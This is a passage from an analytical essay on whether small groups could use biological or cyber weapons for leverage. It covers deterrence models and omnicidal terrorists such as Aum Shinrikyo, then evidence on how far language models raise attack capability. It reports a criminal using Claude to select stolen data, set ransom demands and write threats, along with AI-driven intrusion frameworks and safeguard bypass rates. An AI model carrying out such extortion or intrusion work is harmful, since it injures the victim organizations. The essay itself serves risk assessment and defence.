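The sane members could instead hand the weapon to their most extreme colleague. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a threat becomes more credible if the person who controls it is less worried about the consequences. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan similarly let military commanders launch nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. But this would be a poor way for a small group to get a settlement, because someone willing to release a pandemic after a refusal may also reject a deal that everyone else accepts, and the others could no longer stop him.

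### Surviving one's own attack

If the group's members could protect themselves, they would lose less by attacking. This has little effect in the formula, where cutting *k* from 1 to 0 raises the group's share only from 44.5 to 45. It has a much larger effect on whether the coalition believes the threat, because the members would no longer be threatening to kill themselves.

The group would still need something to gain from attacking. If 10 units of the pie survived the pandemic and the group had an even chance of seizing them, attacking would be worth 5 units, and the group would want at least that much to hold back. This is the only one of the four methods that could give the group an ordinary selfish reason to attack after a refusal. But its real chance would be much lower than even, because a pandemic that killed most people would still leave many millions of others alive, and a few hundred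 people could hardly take the world from them. The group would also depend on farms, power plants and hospitals that other people used to run.

Protection is also a bad signal. If the group keeps it secret, the coalition will still think the threat is suicidal. If the group reveals it, the coalition learns that protection is possible and can try to obtain it for everyone, which reduces *D*. The members could still call off the attack before making it, but they would also have to trust protection that they could not safely test.

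### Why disease makes a poor threat

Biberman writes in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that experts have long thought biological weapons more likely to harm their users than their targets. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, citing their "potentially uncontrollable consequences", and considered them unreliable strategic deterrents. Contagious disease also has other disadvantages as a threat compared with nuclear and cyber attack.

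| | Nuclear attack | Cyberattack | Contagious disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the victim notices | None | From seconds to more than a year | Days to weeks |
| Attacker's control once it starts | Can stop firing, but not the fallout | Can often stop it | Almost none |
| Safe demonstration | A test explosion | Possible, but may use up the method | None that proves it would spread |
| Can the attacker undo it? | No | Often | No |

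The delay before anyone recognizes an outbreak makes it harder to use one attack to back up a demand. The victim of a nuclear explosion knows at once that something terrible has happened and that another bomb might follow. But an outbreak could be well under way before anyone connected it with a demand, and by then a concession would not stop it.

Demonstrating the threat is an even bigger problem. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, Kahn (1962) imagined a country setting off a nuclear weapon or two as a warning in a quarrel over fishing rights. Exploding a bomb over empty ocean shows what the next one could do to a city. With a contagious disease, the coalition wants to know whether it would spread around the world and kill people, and the group making the threat can prove that completely only by letting it happen.

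A safer demonstration, such as sending a sample, would prove less. The coalition's scientists might conclude that the sample was dangerous, but they could not be sure how it would spread among billions of people. They would also start work on countermeasures, and investigators would try to trace the sample, as the FBI did with the uranium powder from Wilmington.

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons, made a similar argument about states in *Physics Favors Deterrence; Biology Doesn't* (2015), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The superpowers could display their nuclear forces because this didn't help anyone defend against them. A state that reveals a biological weapon gives its enemy a chance to prepare vaccines, treatments and masks. A single defector can expose a weapon the state keeps secret, and Koblentz names several officials who exposed the Soviet and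 Iraqi programmes. A faction of a few hundred people has fewer potential defectors than a state, but any one of them could still expose its weapon.

Nuclear weapons can also harm the country that uses them. Smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to cause a nuclear winter, with crop failures even in countries that took no part in the war. An article for the Federation of American Scientists reports that military officials have sometimes said the prospect of nuclear winter makes deterrence more effective. It increases what an enemy stands to lose, but it also gives the state making the threat another reason not to carry it out, so the officials are right only if the enemy still expects retaliation.

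### Proposals for a biological deterrent

Baum (2015), in *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, looked for weapons that could replace large nuclear arsenals without risking a global catastrophe, and tentatively concluded that this was feasible. His candidates included biological weapons, but only non-contagious ones, because a pandemic would itself be a global catastrophe.

Even this proposal met strong opposition. Koblentz wrote his article in response to it. Other replies on Baum's *Debate Page* include *Bringing a Knife to a Gunfight*, by the medical historian Martin Furmanski, and *Bioweapons Not an Alternative to Nuclear Weapons*, by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Baum answered in *On Winter-Safe Deterrence and Biological Weapons* that his idea didn't depend on any one weapon, and that he hoped threats against infrastructure alone would be enough.

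Biberman thinks genetically engineered weapons would be nearly impossible to deter, because they could take countless forms and victims might not notice an attack or be able to trace it. If she is right, this helps someone who only wants to do harm. As with Stuxnet, though, an attack that nobody notices can't win a concession.

Mirror bacteria would be the closest biological equivalent of Kahn's machine. These synthetic organisms, which nobody has yet made, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) warns that they could escape immune systems and natural predators, causing pandemics and the collapse of ecosystems, and that countermeasures would probably fail. According to the paper, making them would probably take at least ten years, though an investment of $500 million to $1 billion might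 shorten this. That puts mirror bacteria far beyond the means of most small groups for now.

Cuéllar and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria should be easier to prohibit than nuclear weapons were, because nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage and mirror bacteria appear to have no substantial benefits. They don't discuss deterrence. If leverage depended only on how much harm a weapon could do, one that could destroy nearly everything would give its owner a lot of leverage, and the comparison with nuclear weapons would be too optimistic. The comparison is much stronger if leverage depends on whether the owner would use the weapon. Someone who released mirror bacteria would have no safe place to go and no way to end the attack in return for a concession. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, one scientist says the bacteria would remain in the environment "basically forever".

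## Groups that would bargain and groups that want destruction itself

A group that cannot survive its own attack has no reason to attack unless it wants destruction itself. Schelling thought that terrorists who managed to build a nuclear bomb would probably want something other than destruction. He made the argument in a 1982 article, "Thinking about Nuclear Terrorism", and returned to it in a 2005 essay for the *Wall Street Journal*.

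Schelling wrote that building a bomb would take at least six highly qualified scientists and many machinists and technicians. They would work in seclusion for weeks or months, with little to talk about except what the bomb was for, and would feel entitled to a say in how to use it. He expected them to conclude that the bomb was most useful for influence. If they could prove they had it, which he thought possible without exploding it, they would gain something like the status of a nation. They might threaten military targets and keep the bomb if the threat worked.

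*Schelling on Who Will Have the Bomb?*, a passage from Thomas Schelling's 1984 book *Choice and Consequence*, contrasts an organization of planners with small groups that had "more passion than perseverance". The difficulty of building a bomb would exclude those groups but not the planners.

In *Nuclear Terrorism*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Marrs (1994) was even more confident that terrorists could use a bomb to bargain. He thought they could compel a state as well as deter it, because they had no territory for it to retaliate against. Like Schelling, he assumed they would have political aims and care what they would lose by attacking.

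Schelling's 1982 article opened by forecasting that some organization other than a government might acquire nuclear weapons in the 1980s or, failing that, the 1990s. In 2011 he acknowledged that this hadn't happened. In the blog post *Nuclear Terrorism*, Farley recounts that Schelling now listed the many steps a group would have to complete, and asks why none of the experts had seen these difficulties in 1982. But Schelling had not changed his mind about what the bomb's builders would do. *Schelling on nuclear terrorism* (2011) quotes his prediction that they would think exploding it over Los Angeles, Vladivostok or Bremen would "waste" it.

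Other experts made similar forecasts. Kocher's *How Likely Is Nuclear Terrorism?* reports that the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg wrote in 2008 that many of the specialists he had spoken to put the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in the United States within ten years as high as 50 per cent. No such explosion occurred, but this is weak evidence against the forecasts, because ten years without one would be only about twice as likely if the true chance were 1 per cent as if it were 50 per cent. No terrorist group is known to have had a nuclear bomb, so Schelling's prediction about what such a group would do with one is untested.

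### When a weapon no longer needs an organization

Schelling's argument depends on the weapon being hard to build. Suppose 90 groups want a weapon to bargain with and 10 want to use it. If building it takes years of disciplined teamwork, perhaps 20 per cent of the bargainers succeed but only 2 per cent of the destroyers, so about one armed group in 90 wants destruction. If the weapon becomes so easy to build that 90 per cent of both kinds succeed, the number of armed bargainers grows 4.5 times and the number of armed destroyers 45 times, and one armed group in ten wants destruction.

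Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would like to exterminate humanity, out of despair, delusion or a private belief system. An attempt that required a group would need most of its members to share that wish, and few ideologies could persuade them to.

RISE, a small group in Chicago in the early 1970s, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with environmentally enlightened revolutionaries. It had to recruit people, and some of them went to the police. Someone who could work alone would have avoided that risk.

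*Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) compares two imagined worlds. In the first, almost everybody has access to many weapons that could destroy the world. In the second, a quarter of the population has access to one such weapon. The second world would be more dangerous, though it looks safer, if it were the only one where some people wanted to use such a weapon.

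### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is a difficult case for Schelling's argument, because it had the kind of organization he described. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that Aum had to bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, the sect sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device to cause earthquakes.

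The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* describes several failed biological attacks. In 1990, Aum targeted the Imperial Palace and the Japanese parliament, among other places, and nobody noticed. A 1993 attempt also injured no one. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts*, concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the group. Aum had more success with chemical weapons. On March 20, 1995, its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

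Aum's scientists therefore had years to decide that their weapons were best used for influence. But Aum made no demand before the subway attack and denied responsibility afterwards. One probable reason is that the scientists had little say. Schelling imagined experts arguing over how to use their bomb, whereas Aum's experts worked for a man they considered holy.

Aum's motives were also more mixed than its prophecies suggest. In 1994, it had used nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, where its targets included judges hearing a land dispute it was involved in. It attacked the subway two days before a planned police raid, probably in part to disrupt the police. So Aum wanted some things that a government could have given it, such as being left alone by the police, but this would have given it more time to work on its weapons.

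Aum's case partly supports Schelling, since the difficulty of biological weapons prevented the group from causing a catastrophe with them. But the difficulty did not make Aum want to bargain, and its failed attacks might have succeeded if they had required less skill.

### Why anyone would want this

*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) separates dangerous people's aims from their motives and distinguishes four aims. Kallenborn and Ackerman's examples can illustrate each one.

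| Aim | Example | Who would survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a large part of humanity | RISE | A small group of revolutionaries |
| Destroy civilization | Ted Kaczynski | People living without modern technology |
| Start an apocalyptic war | Aum Shinrikyo | Asahara and, presumably, his followers |
| Cause human extinction | Gaia Liberation Front, which calls humanity a "virus" in its manifesto | Nobody |

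Only the last aim is omnicidal in the strict sense of wanting all of humanity destroyed. The other three require survivors, so a group with one of these aims should avoid a weapon that would make the Earth uninhabitable. But a plan that spares a few hundred people is nearly as bad for everyone else as one that spares nobody.

Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ideologies that could motivate a whole group. Some religious and new-age movements believe that a corrupt world must end before a better one can begin. Extreme environmentalists think that other species can flourish only if humanity, or at least its civilization, disappears. Strong negative utilitarians want to minimize suffering and give no weight to happiness, so they could conclude that ending all life would be kind. The philosopher R. N. Smart described such a "benevolent world-exploder" in 1958. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman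 knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted this third view.

Two years later, on May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, acted on a similar idea when he set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) explains the beliefs behind the attack. Antinatalists, such as the philosopher David Benatar, argue that having children is wrong because life brings suffering. Efilists (from "life" spelled backwards) extend this to all sentient beings and think it would be best if all life ended. Bartkus considered himself a promortalist. Promortalists add that it is better for sentient beings to die sooner, whether or not they choose to.

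Prosecutors accused a second man, Daniel Park, of sending Bartkus chemicals for explosives. According to Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*, they said the two men shared an ideology. Park died a few weeks after they charged him. The explosion did not harm the clinic's stored embryos or bring Bartkus any closer to his aim of ending all life, and he would have greatly valued a more powerful weapon.

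### How rare are they?

Nobody has a good estimate of how common such people are. The *Washington Post* analyzed American attacks between July 2024 and December 2025 whose perpetrators had left written explanations. Μυράτ's *Δολοφόνοι χωρίς αιτία* ("Killers without a Cause"), a Greek account of the analysis, reports that six of the 17 attacks fitted a nihilistic pattern of contempt for humanity or a wish to see civilization collapse. Even if the 17 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 14 to 62 per cent. They are not a random sample, because attackers with strange beliefs may be more likely to write them down. The pattern also includes people who hated society without wanting everyone dead.

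Among organized groups, the share seems much smaller. Kallenborn and Ackerman name about five that held one of these ideologies, including Heaven's Gate, whose members killed only themselves. Five would be less than 1 per cent of the 648 terrorist groups on Jones and Libicki's list, but the comparison is very rough because some of the five never attacked anyone and would not belong on it.

Both figures describe people who mostly had guns or ordinary explosives. The coalition needs to know how common destroyers are among people who could cause a catastrophe, but there is almost no evidence on this. Bleek counts only one other known attempt like Aum's by a non-state actor to make and spread biological weapons, the anthrax letters of 2001. Their sender showed no sign of wanting to end the world.

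Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term. They think engineered disease is the only existing type of weapon with which terrorists could plausibly do it on their own, and that making and using one would take expertise far beyond that of a typical terrorist organization. Terrorists might also trick nuclear states into fighting each other, or sabotage something that protects humanity, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. Sabotage could take only modest skill, but in the asteroid case it would matter only if one were heading for Earth.

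This assessment covers extinction and the global collapse of civilization, and does not estimate how likely smaller catastrophes are. A group that tried to kill everyone and killed ten million people would have failed, but the coalition would still have suffered a terrible loss. Kallenborn and Ackerman also warn that artificial intelligence and other technologies could considerably lower the barriers.

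### Why no share is enough

Suppose again that the whole prize is worth 1. A group can make an attack that has a chance *s* of destroying everything and would cost its members *k*. They value destruction at *W*, measured on the same scale as shares of the prize. Attacking is worth *sW* − *k* to them, so this is their reservation value. The coalition would lose everything with probability *s*, so it would concede at most *s*. A deal is therefore possible only if

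*sW* − *k* < *s*, or equivalently *W* < 1 + *k*/*s*.

If the members have nothing they would mind losing, *k* is zero, and the bargaining range is empty whenever they value destruction at least as much as the whole prize. Lowering the attack's chance of success does not make a deal possible, because it reduces what the coalition would concede and what the group would demand by the same proportion.

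Suppose, for example, that the attack has a 10 per cent chance of success and the group values destruction at twice the whole prize. If *k* is 0.001, the group would want at least 0.199 of the prize, but the coalition would concede at most 0.1. Punishment could close the gap only if it raised *k* above 0.1, which is difficult when the attackers expect to die in the attack and are content to do so.

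This group would still give up attacking for some share, though one the coalition won't concede. An omnicidal group wouldn't do so for any share, because none could be worth as much to it as destruction. It might accept a share and still be just as likely to attack, so the coalition should concede nothing to it. As with a total spoiler, paying it would make things worse if it spent the money on its weapon.

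Torres's distinction between aims and motives suggests an exception. Some people want destruction only as a means to something else, and a very rich coalition might be able to offer them that instead. If most people eventually live in space, for example, the coalition could leave much of the Earth to wild animals, which might satisfy some extreme environmentalists. A negative utilitarian might accept a reliable ban on creating suffering minds. In the model, such an offer is worth far more to the group than what the coalition gives up, so a deal could exist even though no ordinary share would be enough. But the coalition has little to offer someone who hates humanity for its own sake or believes that God has commanded the apocalypse.

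### Telling the two kinds apart

Suppose ten groups each claim to have a catastrophic weapon and demand 1 unit from a pie of 100. Nine are extortionists. Most of their threats are bluffs, but each extortionist has a 5 per cent chance of attacking if the coalition refuses, and none will attack if given the unit. The tenth is a destroyer, which has a 50 per cent chance of attacking whatever the coalition does. The coalition would lose 40 units in each attack. It can't tell which group is which, so it has to treat all ten alike.

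| Policy | Cost of policy | Expected loss from the nine | Expected loss from the destroyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Pay everyone | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Spend 10 on defences that stop half of all attacks | 10 | 9 | 10 | 29 |
| Pay everyone and build the defences | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Paying all ten groups costs 10 units and prevents the 18 units of loss expected from the extortionists, so it is better than refusing them all. But it does not reduce the 20 units of loss expected from the destroyer, and the chance of at least one attack falls only from about 68 to 50 per cent. If all nine extortionists were bluffing, the coalition would spend the 10 units without preventing any loss.

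Defences reduce the danger from both kinds of group. Once the coalition has built them, paying everyone would cost another 10 and save only 9, so the coalition does better to refuse. The destroyer worsens the extortionists' position by giving the coalition a reason to build defences that also weaken their threats. If defences were more expensive or the extortionists more serious, paying them would be worthwhile.

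Knowing which group was the destroyer would help the coalition mainly by letting it concentrate its police on one group instead of ten, which might prevent the whole loss of 20. The coalition could also avoid paying that group, but this would save only 1 unit.

A demand is some evidence that a group wants to bargain. An extortionist has to ask for something, while a destroyer has no need to contact anyone, and neither Aum nor Bartkus did. If a destroyer were only a fifth as likely as an extortionist to make a demand, the chance that any given demand came from a destroyer would be about 2 per cent instead of 10. The coalition could then negotiate with more confidence, but the most dangerous group would probably not take part in the negotiations.

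If the coalition paid every group that made demands and hunted every group that didn't, a clever group that wanted only destruction would make demands too. The coalition could respond by paying only groups that surrendered their weapons. An extortionist might accept those terms, while a group that wanted only destruction would lose its chance to cause it. This distinguishes the two only if the coalition can confirm the surrender, which is hardest when the weapon is software or knowledge.

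### Could inclusion reduce recruitment?

A more inclusive settlement might reduce recruitment by a group that wants destruction itself, even if no share of the settlement would satisfy that group. Exclusion makes some ethnic groups more likely to rebel, and people who see no place for themselves in the future may be more willing to listen to those who want destruction.

Aum was already violent before it lost an election. In November 1989, its members murdered a lawyer who was campaigning against the sect, along with his wife and baby son. All 25 of its candidates lost in the general election of February 1990, and it began working on biological weapons that year. Kallenborn and Ackerman, as well as The Strategist, describe Aum as turning to violence after it failed to win seats in parliament, but the loss may instead have made Asahara more ambitious. A few seats probably would not have satisfied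 a man who expected to rule after the apocalypse.

The argument is more convincing for followers than for leaders. Aum had thousands of members, most of whom knew nothing about its weapons and had joined for religious reasons. If fewer people had wanted what Aum offered, Asahara would have had less money and fewer scientists. But this benefit also shrinks as weapons become easier to make. Halving the number of recruits could stop an attack that needs twenty people, but it would only reduce the chance of an attack that one person can carry out.

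Some grievances have nothing to do with exclusion. In a recording quoted in Μυράτ's article, Bartkus complained that nobody had obtained his consent before bringing him into existence, a grievance that no division of the future could have remedied.

Inclusion might do more good by giving the people around a would-be attacker a reason to report him. RISE's recruits exposed it, and Ted Kaczynski's brother reported him to the FBI. A faction with a secure share of the future would have a lot to lose if one of its members caused a catastrophe, so it might watch its extremists more closely than any outsider could. However, the informers in these two cases didn't need such a share to come forward. People close to an attacker may also share his beliefs, as did the person who prosecutors say helped Bartkus.

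## How far AI has lowered the cost of biological and cyber attack

Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks failed. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might have helped the group, since they can explain techniques and spot mistakes. They can also carry out much of a cyberattack themselves. As of early December 2026, the evidence that LLMs help attackers is far stronger for cyberattacks than for biological ones.

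### A laboratory trial with novices

The main experiment on biology is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026). In 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on recovering an infectious virus from its genetic material. Of these, 77 could use LLMs and 76 had only the internet. Four people with LLMs completed the main workflow (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent).

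The difference is not statistically significant, but nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. A trial of this size would detect a doubling of the success rate only about a quarter of the time. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the separate tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The LLMs may therefore have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their chances of success.

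Readers disagreed about why the LLMs had helped so little. Some pointed to tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire only by doing laboratory work. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to find out.

In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method before doing anything by hand. A closer analysis found that only 29 of the 60 people with LLMs who got that far used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. The original analysis had suggested that 56 of the 60 chose the right materials but only 12 finished the task, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the problem. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones.

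The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If all 60 participants had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, more than half would have failed, and this was only one of several tasks. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

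### Why tests and laboratories disagree

LLMs help people much more with problems they can solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate on such problems in biology as novices with only the internet.

A written test gives the model a clear question and the facts it needs, but a novice in a laboratory may leave out an important fact or fail to notice a wrong answer, and then has to carry out the advice by hand. Small failure rates also compound over a long procedure. If there are five steps and a novice has a 60 per cent chance of getting each one right, only 8 per cent of attempts succeed. An LLM that raised the chance to 70 per cent at every step would roughly double the success rate, to 17 per cent, while one that made only a single step certain would raise it to 13 per cent.

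The trial could make a real attack look easier or harder than it would be. Its organizers supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a secret group would have to obtain without alerting anyone, and causing a pandemic would take much more than producing a virus in a dish. But the participants worked alone for eight weeks, while a committed group could divide the work and spend years on it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak barrier because the simplest kinds of misuse would take only basic laboratory skills.

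### Help for people who already know biology

AI may be more dangerous in the hands of trained biologists than in the hands of novices. Experts see organizations that already have laboratories and staff as the more immediate risk, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of reporting by the Guardian. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London explains that AI amplifies the expertise these organizations already have but does not remove the need for it.

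In its June 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

In September, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, all the users were researchers outside the United States, and Anthropic banned their accounts. One case involved a dangerous strain of bird flu. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so these cases don't show that anyone meant harm. In India, police investigated a doctor and several others on suspicion of using chatbots to learn how to make the poison ricin, but it isn't clear that the answers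 helped.

Experts told Australia's ABC, according to a summary in Lianhe Zaobao, that an attacker would still need practical skill and tens of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment and materials. A few hundred people could raise that much, but they would be more likely to lack the skill or the biological materials, which are hard to get. The experts worry that laboratory automation will also make skill less important.

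### Simulated cyberattacks

An AI system can carry out a cyberattack without anyone doing physical work, so computer tests resemble real attacks much more closely in cyber than in biology. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether new models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of an attack on a small and weakly defended company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations, so the advance was not limited to one company.

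AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, announced that the two OpenAI models had broken into it. The network took five months to build, and the models broke in the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The run counts below come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

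| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These models began with an objective and worked out the rest without human help. But AISI had turned off their safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The network had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own premises, which is now unusual. On the other hand, AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

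In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top level in its safety framework. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Patience (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that in September it became the first OpenAI model to cross this threshold.

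Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, used challenges that involve real software and hardware. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 17 per cent. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

### Attacks on real organizations

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish it. This is the nearest real case to a small excluded group using AI to gain leverage. Claude helped decide which data to take, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the threats. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

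AI let one criminal do work that would normally have taken a team. But each organization risked only the release of its own data, so adding victims made the scheme more profitable without giving any one victim more reason to concede. The total harm to the country was still tiny compared with a catastrophe.

Criminals now use AI software made for authorized security testing to carry out attacks. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes how the software, released in July 2026, directs LLMs through the stages of an intrusion, which lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks. Various attackers have used it since at least August, and some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. One campaign took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions,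 and another gave attackers a way to reach more than 2,250 customers of a single backup service. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports the FBI's assessment that even small groups can run several campaigns at once.

Governments have also been attacked. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* reports that an attack disrupted the Commission's payroll and medical reimbursement systems for ten days, though staff were still paid. Researchers linked the attack to ARTEX, but nobody has confirmed who was responsible. In late November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took its online services down after an attack, though pension and welfare payments continued. The prime minister said the attack was AI-enabled but did not explain what AI had contributed, according to *Cyberattack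 on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It also said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and available to more people.

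### How quickly the tools spread

Companies can restrict who uses their best models. OpenAI says that, in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky. These controls don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cites AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months. He expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities in 2027. If the lag holds, a coalition that keeps a dangerous model from small groups delays their access to a similar one by only a few months. The coalition also can't withdraw an open model once it has been released. ARTEX's developer removed the original code in October, but copies kept spreading, and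 by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 installations exposed on the internet.

Some things needed for an attack will stay hard to get. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable AI tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still contribute, such as niche skills, insiders, and operations that combine computers with physical machinery. A group of a few hundred people can download a model, but it may not have an insider at a power company.

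### Attack first, defence later

Cheaper tools help defenders as well. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examine how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. In their models of land invasions and software attacks, more investment favours the attacker when both sides start with little, and the defender when both already have a lot. An army too small to guard its whole border leaves gaps that a larger invading force can exploit. Once the defenders can cover the border, more troops on both sides mostly help the defence.

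Software can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance *x* of finding each one. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the flaws they find that defenders miss, on average 100*x*(1 − *x*). As *x* grows, this number rises until each side finds half the flaws and then falls, though only for people who install the fixes.

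| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the owner installs every fix | Usable flaws if the owner installs none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

An attacker may need only one flaw, and even in the last row, with every fix installed, there is a 63 per cent chance that the attackers have at least one they can use. Defenders may therefore have to search very thoroughly before they feel much safer. The model treats the two searches as independent, which probably makes the defenders' position look worse than it is, since two sides with similar AI models would tend to find the same flaws.

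Who gets a better model first greatly affects how many software flaws attackers can use. If a program has 100 flaws and defenders find and fix 90 per cent of them while attackers find half, the attackers can use about 5. If defenders find half and attackers find 90 per cent, the attackers can use about 45. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to a small number of large software companies for this reason. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security* reports that Mozilla used it to find 271 flaws in a version of the Firefox browser. A similar search of an earlier version with an older model had found only 22. A four-to-six-month lead gives defenders time to repeat this with each new generation of models.

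Software repairs are becoming cheaper too. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at about $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. British pilot schemes have helped find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

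The column for owners who install nothing is the main reason for pessimism. Many organizations run old systems that they can't easily update, and a published fix may also help attackers work out the flaw. The NCSC predicts a divide between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. A well-run bank may therefore reach the stage that favours defence years before a small hospital does.

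Defence against disease also becomes much more effective once each case causes fewer than one new infection. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If defenders block half of transmission, each case causes 1.5 new ones, and 100 cases grow to nearly 5,800 after ten rounds of infection. If they block 70 per cent, each case causes 0.9, and the 100 cases shrink to about 35. Cleaner indoor air and good masks could help block transmission of many airborne diseases, including new ones. If a more skilled attacker made a disease that spread to six people instead of three, defenders would have to block more than 83 per cent of transmission to make the outbreak shrink.

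A vaccine takes much longer to deploy than a software update. AI might help design one within days, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it would still take months. An attacker also faces slow physical work, but only in one laboratory, while defenders have to protect billions of people. AI could therefore favour the attacker for longer in biology than in software, unless governments build protection before an outbreak.

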